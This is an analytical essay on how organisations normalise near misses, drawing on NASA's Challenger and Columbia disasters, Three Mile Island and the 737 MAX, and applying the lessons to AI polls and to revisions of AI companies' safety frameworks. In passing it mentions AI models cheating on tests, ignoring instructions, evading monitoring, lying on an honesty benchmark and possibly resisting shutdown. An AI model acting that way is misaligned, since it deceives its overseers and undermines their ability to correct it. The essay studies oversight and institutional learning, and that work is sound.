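Polls suggest that people have noticed AI, which would make the laboratory results matter less. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each.

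| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% |
| Gallup: more harm than good | not asked | not asked | 40% | 31% | 31% |

Concern about AI did not fall as its use spread, so people were not simply getting used to it. Pew found that concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023. About half of adults then remained concerned while the share who had ever used ChatGPT nearly doubled, from 18% in the summer of 2023 to 34% in early 2025.

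But the figures don't match an optimist's expectations either. Nearly all of the rise in concern came between December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and August 2023. Models improved enormously between 2023 and 2025, so concern should have kept rising if people were noticing the improvement and found it worrying.

This looks more like a response to an event than to a trend. ChatGPT was a modest technical step, since OpenAI built it on a family of models that outside developers could already use. But everyone else went from being unable to talk to such a system one month to being able to the next, the same kind of yes-or-no change that impressed people in the lake experiment. The public may notice AI mainly at moments like this, so a long series of small improvements could draw little further reaction, even from people who remain worried.

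Gallup's figures are more consistent with habituation. The share of people who think AI does more harm than good fell by nine percentage points in a year and then stayed down, with most people choosing "equal amounts". The two polls are compatible, since a person can feel uneasy about a technology without thinking that its harms exceed its benefits. The fall could mean that people had stopped noticing real harms, or that they had tried AI and found it less harmful than they feared. Moore and colleagues faced the same ambiguity with the weather and resolved it by measuring mood separately. Doing the same for AI would require a measure of harm that does not depend on what people think of AI, and no national survey includes one.

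### What people are worried about

Even a clear rise in concern would not show that people had noticed AI systems becoming more capable. They might have been reacting to a data centre, a higher electricity bill or a relative losing a job. The timing rules out some of these explanations for the rise that Pew measured. Data centres and electricity prices became a widespread political complaint only around 2025, when concern had already been level for two years. The hacking incidents of 2026 came even later.

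Jobs are a more plausible cause. In another Pew survey, published in 2025, 64% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years. But when Pew asked people who rated AI's risks as high to explain why, the most common theme was that it weakens human skills and relationships. This concern is real, but it has little to do with the dangers that safety frameworks cover. A legislator responding to it might restrict chatbots in schools and do nothing about testing the most capable models.

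Polls from 2026 are harder to interpret because data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and attacks by AI agents all became more prominent at about the same time as the models improved. An increase in concern would fit the shock view as well as the view that people notice gradual progress. A household angry about its electricity bill might also give a pollster the same answer as one frightened by the attack on Hugging Face. To separate these explanations, a pollster would have to survey the same people repeatedly and compare those who live near a new data centre with those who do not. A rise in concern only near the data centres would be little help in judging whether anyone was following the technology.

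### The people who see the faults

Vaughan's theory of normalization concerned engineers rather than the public. These engineers saw damaged seals after flight after flight and gradually came to regard the damage as acceptable. The equivalent group in AI is the staff who read test results and see models cheat on tasks or ignore instructions. They could grow used to things that would alarm an outsider even while half of the country worried about AI.

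When Pew surveyed about 1,000 American AI experts in 2024, 15% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 51% of the public. This gap is weak evidence of normalization, because people who choose to work on a technology usually like it, and experts may have better grounds for their optimism. The experts were also about as likely as the public (56% versus 58%) to worry that the government would regulate AI too little. General enthusiasm about AI is also a poor predictor of how someone will respond to an odd result in their routine work.

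No published experiment appears to compare how people judge gradual and sudden progress in AI, though one would not be hard to run. Researchers could show experienced evaluators test reports on successive models and ask whether the company should release each model. One group would see ten reports in which the rate at which the model evades its monitoring rises gradually from zero to 4%. A second group would see nine reports of zero and then one of 4%. A third would see only the final report. If the first group approved the last model more often than the third, small steps would have made people too lenient. If those two groups agreed and only the second was stricter, the gradual change would have done no harm, and the sudden jump would have alarmed people.

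## Do organisations learn from near misses or come to accept them?

Something close to that experiment took place at NASA between 1981 and 1986. After space shuttle flights, engineers took apart the booster rockets and inspected the seals. They repeatedly found damage that the design did not allow for, but NASA continued to approve further flights.

Each damaged seal was a near miss, and the argument over gradual progress depends heavily on such events. If weak systems come before strong ones, there should be many near misses before the first disaster. In the model from the first section, a near miss adds to *E* if people treat it as a failure that happened to do no harm. If they count it as a success, it adds to *e* instead, and more near misses leave oversight weaker.

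### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Morton Thiokol, NASA's contractor, built each space shuttle booster from steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against burning gas. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which William Rogers chaired in 1986, traced the trouble to a test in 1977. The joint opened slightly under pressure, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, and he drafted two more protest memos over the next two years. Thiokol saw no serious problem, and NASA kept the design.

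In November 1981, on the shuttle's second mission, hot gas eroded the main O-ring in one joint to a depth of 0.053 inches, the first such damage in flight. Nobody raised it at the top-level review before the next launch. A year later, further tests persuaded managers at Marshall that the second O-ring might not seal if the main one failed. NASA's rules required a working backup, so headquarters waived the rule in March 1983, less than a week before a launch. Managers at NASA and Thiokol continued to describe the second O-ring as a backup.

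In February 1984, O-rings in two joints eroded on the same flight. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed in a laboratory test. NASA approved the next flight on that basis, thereby accepting a limited depth of erosion, which had been a sign that the joint was not working as designed.

One of NASA's safety checks made O-ring damage more common. Technicians tested the joints by pumping in air, which blew holes in the putty that shielded the O-rings. When they doubled the pressure at the nozzle joints to 100 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56%, and when they doubled it again, to 88%. Engineers knew about the effect but kept the higher pressure because at lower pressures the putty could hide a ring that did not seal.

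The coldest shuttle launch up to then took place in January 1985, with the joints at 53°F. Gas got past the main O-ring in two of the joints between booster segments, and heat reached a backup O-ring for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made the leak more likely and that the next flight might behave the same way, but judged the condition acceptable. Its analysis filled 18 pages at one level of review, but only a single page reached the top level, and that page did not mention temperature.

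A nozzle joint from a flight that April was more badly damaged. Its main O-ring had never sealed, and hot gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum, then begun to erode the second ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which meant that no shuttle could fly until someone had resolved the problem or shown that it would not recur. He then waived the constraint for each of the next six flights and for *Challenger*'s last flight, while the managers above him did not know that the constraint existed.

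In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close out old problems. Thiokol's Brian Russell proposed closing this problem, although engineers were still working on a fix. He later told the Rogers Commission that he did so because he had been asked to.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan found that people mostly followed NASA's procedures, including those for waivers, and sincerely thought the booster joint safe. She rejected the popular account that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. The official who signed the 1983 waiver recalled that the boosters had seemed among the least worrying parts of the programme.

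Her account fits the managers better than it fits some of the engineers. In July 1985, Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly warned in writing that a failed joint could kill the crew. His colleague Robert Ebeling came to think the company should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the seals. These men had learned from the near miss in April, but their alarm did not reach the people who approved launches.

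### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F for the next morning's launch. Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by telephone not to launch below 53°F, the lowest temperature in their experience. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger when asked, and another participant pointed out that a joint had also leaked at 75°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

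Thiokol's managers then left the call for about half an hour. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol recommended launching. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its claim to be ready, but that evening "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He did not notice the reversal until days later. The lack of data below 53°F would usually have been a reason to wait, but it favoured launching once Thiokol had to prove that it wasn't ready.

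The engineers could not have met that burden anyway. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five joints had held on the morning of the disaster. Any proof that cold joints always fail would therefore have been wrong.

The managers had better evidence than they used. They compared only the flights with damaged seals, whose temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no pattern. Nobody at NASA or Thiokol had compared these with the undamaged flights. According to the Rogers Commission, all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300.

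### What 24 safe flights could show

Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before *Challenger*'s last flight. Even at a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, there is about a 79% chance of 24 flights without a loss, so that record was little reason to prefer the managers' estimate.

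If each flight has the same independent chance *p* of ending in disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights is (1 − *p*)^24. The highest *p* that the record leaves plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one at which this chance is 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.12.

So 24 safe flights could not rule out a risk of about 12% per flight. To support the managers' figure by the same standard, NASA would have needed about 300,000 consecutive safe flights. The record was also weak evidence for choosing between the two estimates. A person who began by thinking them equally likely should have ended up 56% confident in the managers' estimate and 44% confident in the engineers'.

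Experience with other rockets suggested a much higher risk. Louis Ullian, the safety officer for the launch range, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fair for a mature design, which would mean about 1 in 25 for a shuttle with two boosters. At that rate, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be 38%. NASA officials replied that the comparison was unfair because the other rockets carried no crew. NASA eventually lost two of the shuttle's 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

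People can learn more from near misses than from a count of safe flights, but they can misread near misses too. Seven of the 24 flights had damage in the joints between segments, and all seven landed safely. By the same arithmetic, the chance that a damaged joint would destroy the shuttle could still have been as high as 35%. None of those flights had launched in conditions nearly as cold as *Challenger*'s.

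Officials instead noted that the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that a safety factor is a margin for unexpected loads on a part that is otherwise working, and these rings were not supposed to erode at all. The formula that predicted the erosion also fit the data only loosely, with some measurements at twice the predicted depth.

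Feynman found the same decline in safety standards in the shuttle's main engines. The original rule allowed a part to run for half the time that two samples had survived. After turbine blades cracked at 1,375 seconds, the rule let blades run for up to that long. Later, only a complete break counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. He granted that this last change might be justified, since cracks may grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them. But a series of changes that sounded reasonable had used up the original safety margin.

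### Whether NASA kept the lesson

NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months, redesigned the joint and added heaters. The new joint never failed, and the next 87 flights returned safely.

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam fell off *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven people on board. The *Columbia* Accident Investigation Board reported that year that the design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris that could damage the shuttle. Yet foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights with photographs. NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance job. In October 2002, a large piece from the same part of the tank had hit a booster, and managers kept launching shuttles while they studied the problem.

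After the strike on *Columbia*, engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, and managers refused. The board observed that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, the same reversal Lund had described. It concluded that NASA had not fixed the institutional causes of the *Challenger* disaster.

NASA had learned about O-rings and kept that lesson for the life of the shuttle. It is less clear whether NASA forgot the broader lesson or never learned it. The Rogers Commission had asked for a safety office independent of the shuttle programme. NASA created a new office, but much of the safety staff still depended on the programme for money. By the first section's definition, NASA may have had little broad learning to lose, although it also cut the shuttle's budget and workforce heavily in the 1990s.

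### When the near miss was a rehearsal

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania followed a similar near miss at another nuclear plant. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and confusing instrument readings led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and they found the open valve before the core was damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's designer, urged the company to warn other plants. It had not done so by 28 March 1979, when a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there made much the same mistake, but their reactor had been running at nearly full power, and about half of its core melted.

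Barkett and colleagues add that the operators at Three Mile Island were used to handling small anomalies informally, without reporting them, because they could not treat every one as a crisis. This saved time on most days, but it also meant that the written procedures no longer described how people ran the plant.

The 737 MAX had a near miss the day before its first crash. Boeing had updated an old aircraft instead of designing a new one so that it could compete quickly with Airbus and spare airlines expensive pilot training. Larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. According to Barkett and colleagues, Boeing gave MCAS more authority during development and let it rely on a single sensor.

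On 28 October 2018, that sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew switched off the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely. Their entry in the maintenance log left out much of what had happened. The same aircraft crashed the next day with a different crew, killing 189 people.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not ground the 737 MAX after the first crash. Its staff estimated that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft fly while Boeing revised the software. In March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. This case fits poorly with the view that institutions learn from disasters even if they don't learn from near misses, since the FAA grounded the aircraft only after two disasters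 in five months.

Barkett and colleagues note that FAA managers had also overruled their own engineers who raised concerns about the certification. Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft cannot explain the failure alone, because the FAA had delegated such work for decades while flying became much safer. Delegation seems to be dangerous when the engineers doing the work answer to managers with a deadline and the regulator can no longer check it. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the people who act on its behalf and barred companies from interfering with them.

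### What people decide after a near miss

Experiments can show whether near misses themselves make people careless, without the schedules and budgets that complicate the historical cases. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students, along with NASA staff and contractors, rated the manager of a fictional space mission, who made the same decisions in every version. The mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and survived a problem only by luck in the third. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one who failed.

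In the second set of experiments, people had to decide for themselves whether to take a risk, such as driving a Mars rover through bad weather. Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same figures on how often equipment failed, but only one group also read about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. This might be partly sensible, because coming through a hazard unharmed is some evidence that it is survivable. But Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel, and attribute the bolder choices mainly to people feeling safer.

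Professional knowledge does not seem to stop people from taking fewer precautions after a near miss. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) describes studies of floods and hurricanes in which both risk professionals and the public did so.

A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how it is described. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, asked people about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a cruise in hurricane season and running an oil rig in the path of a storm. People took fewer precautions when they read about an earlier escape as a disaster that did not happen, and more when the description made plain that a disaster had almost happened. On PreventionWeb, the researchers call the first kind "resilient" near misses, because the system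 looks robust, and the second kind "vulnerable".

These were mostly hypothetical choices by individuals, and an organisation may do better or worse than its members. Still, the result suggests that staff could easily take a precaution by writing on the report form what would have happened with slightly worse luck, before anyone records the outcome as a success.

### Learning and forgetting in whole industries

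In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied organisations that launched rockets into orbit over many years. Launch failures improved an organisation's later results more than successes did, and what it learned from failure faded more slowly. This only partly supports the optimists, because a rocket explosion is an unmistakable failure, whereas NASA could count four years of shuttle flights as successes despite problems with the seals.

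Pamela Haunschild and colleagues (2015) studied drug companies in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*. After a serious error, a company focused on safety and made fewer errors. Over time, its attention drifted back to other goals and the improvement faded, until another serious error restarted the cycle. This resembles Coffee's account of financial regulation, but the cycle happened inside companies, so lobbyists and a distracted public don't explain it.

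The most direct test of whether organisations learn from near misses comes from airlines. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) covers US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of danger. This matches the laboratory results and is the best evidence that the visibility of the danger affects learning in practice.

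A later case also fits this pattern. In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day and soon stopped Boeing from increasing production. A flight with such obvious damage is hard to count as a success. But two fatal crashes had already embarrassed the FAA and Boeing, which probably made them quicker to act.

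### Industries that did learn

Commercial aviation is the strongest counterexample to the idea that organisations drift towards disaster. According to Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra's *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), a passenger's chance of dying on a flight anywhere in the world fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk kept falling even as crashes became rarer, which would be surprising if organisations learned only from shocks.

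Better engines, navigation and warning systems account for some of this, and no one knows exactly how much the industry's institutions contributed. Two of these institutions address problems like those at NASA. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and serious incidents, publishes its findings and recommends changes. It has been fully independent of the US transport department since 1975. It does not write aviation rules or certify aircraft, so it has no earlier approval of its own to defend when it looks for a cause.

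In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's. This failure led the FAA to set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 1976. Crews and controllers report their mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty.

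Collecting reports does not ensure that anyone acts on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found records of more than 15,000 occasions in just over three years when helicopters and airliners there had come within a nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these cases, they had come much closer. The records were available and could have prompted a change in the helicopter route, but the FAA had not used them.

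American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other plants, now inspect each plant about every two years. The institute reports its grades privately to the company's chief executive, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of the institute, explains that competitors accepted this because each had seen that an accident at any plant could ruin them all. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by around 2000.

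Even so, inspectors at Davis-Besse found in 2002 that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the coolant. The regulator had let the owner postpone the inspection that found the hole. The industry had missed a warning from the same plant in 1977, and after more than twenty years of peer inspection the plant had come close to an accident again.

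### Why studies of disasters cannot give the odds

Researchers chose the cases at the start of this section because they ended in disaster, so those cases cannot show how often drift leads to disaster. If 10 organisations have a disaster after drifting, the rate is 10% if 100 organisations drifted and 0.1% if 10,000 did. Someone who studied only the disasters would find drift in all ten either way, and could not tell which rate was correct.

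Nejc Sedlar and colleagues' (2023) review of 33 studies, which Barkett and colleagues cite, does not solve this problem because it does not compare accident rates between organisations that drifted and similar ones that did not. The review is qualitative and identifies recurring themes, such as production pressure and the lack of bad consequences. Studies of unusually safe organisations have the opposite fault, since some of those organisations may have drifted and been lucky.

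Hindsight also makes a warning look clearer than it was. Ray's memos stand out now because the joint failed, but NASA's managers also heard about many other faults that never hurt anyone, and they could not have flown the shuttle if they had stopped for every warning. The better criticism of NASA is that it flew the shuttle after its own test results had contradicted the reasons for thinking the joint was safe.

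### What distinguishes the learners

A comparison within NASA avoids some of these problems, because both groups shared the agency's leadership, budget and launch schedule. Feynman found no decline in standards among the shuttle's flight software team. A separate group tested the programs as a sceptical customer would. If it found an error late in the process, staff treated the error as serious and traced its cause, even though no shuttle had been in danger. Managers had suggested cutting the tests because the software's record was so good, the same reasoning the booster managers had applied to the seals.

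The software group judged errors against what the program was supposed to do, while the booster managers judged damage against earlier damage. NASA's tracking system followed only problems outside the range of previous flights, so a fault could drop off the list if it happened again. The FAA, by contrast, counted a crack in a turbine blade as a failure whether or not the blade broke. A standard based on the design doesn't loosen because people have seen a fault before, and anyone who wants to relax it has to do so explicitly.

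The organisations that learned also had someone to receive bad news who had no launch or sale to protect. The software testers, the NTSB and the staff who read ASRS reports are all in this position, and so, less completely, are inspectors from another company's reactor. Boisjoly, by contrast, had written to his own vice president. The collision in Washington suggests that, besides giving such people access to reports, organisations must give someone the authority and the duty to act on a pattern. Nobody had been given both for the helicopter route.

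Airlines also make millions of similar flights a year, so investigators can see whether a rule change has worked. That advantage is harder to copy. NASA had 24 shuttle flights, and successive AI models may differ more from one another than shuttle missions did.

Aviation and nuclear power both needed a disaster before they began to learn from near misses. The FAA set up ASRS after 92 people had died, and nuclear operators started inspecting one another after a reactor meltdown. Both industries could survive their disasters, but Barkett and colleagues worry that a large enough AI failure might leave no chance to recover, or be too obscure for investigators to explain.

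## Have AI companies' safety rules followed evidence or competition?

Feynman could trace the decline of NASA's engine standards because NASA had written each version down. AI companies have published safety frameworks since 2023 and revised them many times, so anyone can compare versions in the same way.

That makes it possible to test, as Barkett and colleagues propose, whether companies revise their rules in response to new safety information or to competitors' moves. Barkett and colleagues have not run this test themselves. They predict that if companies are learning, they will qualify or strengthen the thresholds that trigger safeguards. If normalization is under way, they expect procedures to become more permissive and clauses that let a company adjust to its rivals to become more entrenched.

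### How to classify a revision

A revision often tightens one provision and loosens another, so a researcher would have to classify each change separately. A change counts as loosening if it allows something the company had ruled out, and as tightening if it requires something that had been optional. To find what triggered the revision, the researcher would list the incidents, test results, rivals' releases and new laws from a fixed period before it, preferably without knowing whether the rules had been tightened or loosened.

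Stricter rules after an incident suggest learning, and looser rules after a rival's release suggest normalization. But looser rules may also come from learning, if tests show that the company had overestimated a danger. And competition can make rules stricter. Amodei writes that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and that those companies then usually take more interest in the practice.

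Timing alone would be weak evidence of why a company revised its safety rules. Between September 2024 and June 2026, new models broke the record on Epoch AI's index so often that anyone who looked back four months from almost any revision in that period would find a new record. A shorter window would exclude some coincidences, but it might also exclude the real cause, because companies can take months to draft a revision.

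Even a small number of revisions can provide evidence of a link between competition and looser rules. If four of eight revisions loosened the rules, and coders traced exactly those four to competition, the probability of such a match by chance would be 1 in 70. The harder problem is getting coders to agree on what triggered each revision.

They would also disagree about direction, partly because Barkett and colleagues count "qualified" thresholds as a sign of learning. A qualification can make a vague threshold usable or add an exception so broad that the threshold has little effect.

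### The revisions from 2023 to 2026

The table covers the three companies with the longest records. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, and each version, such as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), includes a changelog. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Readers could reasonably dispute some entries in the last column.

| Date | Framework | Main changes | Direction |
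|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | Promises to pause if safeguards fall behind capabilities | First version |
| Dec 2023 | OpenAI, beta | Allows release only if the risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower | First version |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind 1.0 | Names capability levels that call for extra safeguards | First version |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Rewrites the thresholds; allows six months between routine tests, up from three | Mixed |
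| Feb 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | Adds security levels and a plan for deceptive models; says adoption may depend on other developers | Mixed |
| Mar 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Clarifies which thresholds need stronger safeguards and adds one for weapons | Stricter |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Stops tracking persuasion; allows changes after a rival's release | Mostly looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Excludes more insiders from a security standard | Looser |
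| Sept 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Adds harmful manipulation and models that might resist shutdown | Stricter |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Drops the pledge to pause; adds risk reports and outside review | Mixed |
| Apr–July 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4 | Four further revisions | Depends on the provision |

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework and said it would handle the problem through other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Both companies could read the same published research, so new evidence about manipulation can't by itself explain why they moved in opposite directions. They may have disagreed about what a safety framework is for.

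The best evidence for normalization is that the clauses about rivals have grown. In 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. By October 2024, a footnote in its policy allowed lower safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Google DeepMind and OpenAI added their own provisions in early 2025. Barkett and colleagues predicted this kind of entrenchment, but they published the prediction after most of it had happened.

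A written clause can also restrain a company that would otherwise react to rivals without saying so. OpenAI's clause lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

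The reasoning behind these clauses is more convincing for misuse than for accidents. If a criminal can get the same help from a rival's model, one company's refusal prevents little harm. But a company's own agents can cause harm whatever its rivals do. Suppose four companies each have an independent 2% chance per year of disastrously losing control of a system. The chance of at least one such disaster in a year is about 7.8%. If one company eliminates its own risk, the chance falls to about 5.9%, a drop of nearly 2 percentage points. A rival's recklessness is therefore a weak reason for a company to relax its precautions against accidents.

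### When a rule is about to apply

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy suggests that safety rules can change for reasons other than evidence or competition. The policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, includes a security standard meant to stop outsiders from stealing a model. According to Anthropic, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May 2025, the company amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, which it called a minor revision.

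Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied ASL-3 for the first time. No public finding that insiders were less dangerous had preceded the revision, nor had any obvious move by a rival. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic would soon have to meet the standard and found that it could not, or did not want to, meet the broader version. This might count as learning how burdensome the rule is, since a company often finds out what a rule requires only when it tries to comply, but it provides no evidence about the risk.

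The burden of complying also helps to explain the stricter entries. The changes of March and September 2025 mainly added thresholds that, by the companies' own assessments, no released model had yet crossed, so they were easy to comply with at the time. A company can sincerely write strict rules for a distant danger and still find them hard to keep when the danger gets close.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

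Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The policy once had a section on restricting deployment and further scaling, but the main sections of version 3.0 (February 2026) cover recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, and reports on risk.

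Under its new policy, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Anthropic cited the speed of AI development and the lack of federal agreement on regulation. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had learned a lot from more than two years with the policy and wanted to keep what had worked. It had hoped other companies would adopt similar rules and governments would turn them into law. Both had happened to some extent, but more slowly than it wanted.

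Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and argued for the change, gave a reason that sounds more like learning. Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* as saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If a positive test result would force a company to stop while its rivals carried on, its staff would have a strong motive not to find one. Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, put more weight on competition, saying that the company could not make commitments on its own while rivals were "blazing ahead".

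Karnofsky's argument is a good reason to stop letting Anthropic decide alone whether its models have crossed a threshold, but a weaker reason to drop the pledge about what Anthropic would do if they had. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and let an outside evaluator with enough access do the measuring. It began giving evaluators that kind of access eight months later.

The research organisation GovAI was more sympathetic, arguing in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. It valued the new reports but noted that they still relied mostly on Anthropic's own account, and it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also credited Anthropic with announcing the change before it broke the old rule. But he argued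 that people had relied on the promise, so breaking it would make other companies and governments less willing to trust such promises. In a second post on the policy, he read the new version as a plan that Anthropic could change at any time.

Dropping the pledge was erosion by the definition in the first section, however openly Anthropic explained it, because none of its reasons was that the danger had fallen. The other parts of version 3.0 look more like learning. Anthropic now has to publish a report on overall risk every three to six months, and some of those reports go to outside reviewers. Its chief executive, board and other senior overseers also have to approve large advances in capability.

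A researcher trying to identify what triggered version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy would find several candidates in a single week. On the day Anthropic published it, the US defence secretary gave the company until the end of the week to relax its restrictions on military use of its models. Those restrictions belonged to a different policy, and nothing public shows that the ultimatum influenced the revision, but a researcher relying only on dates would have to count it as a trigger.

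Anthropic then revised the policy often. It had reached version 3.3 by 26 May, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Anthropic RSP v3.3 Takes Effect May 26*, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automating AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Frequent revision lets a company act quickly on new evidence, but outsiders have to keep checking which rule applies.

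### Did companies keep the rules they had?

A company can also weaken a safety rule without rewording it, by interpreting it loosely when it is inconvenient. Gallagher's article describes disputes at four companies, drawing on the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety promises. Because the group looks for breaches, her examples can't show how often companies comply.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that it had no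 robust way to test for that ability. Outside critics Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the wording was clear, but nobody had the authority to settle the matter before the release.

Google's dispute was about whether an upgraded model counted as new. An updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations still applied, then that Google had run additional ones. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made Gallagher suspect that users had already been using a new model.

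xAI had a numerical limit, which ought to leave less room for argument. It ruled out releasing any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing the limit, it released a coding model that scored 71.9% and explained that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model scored 49%.

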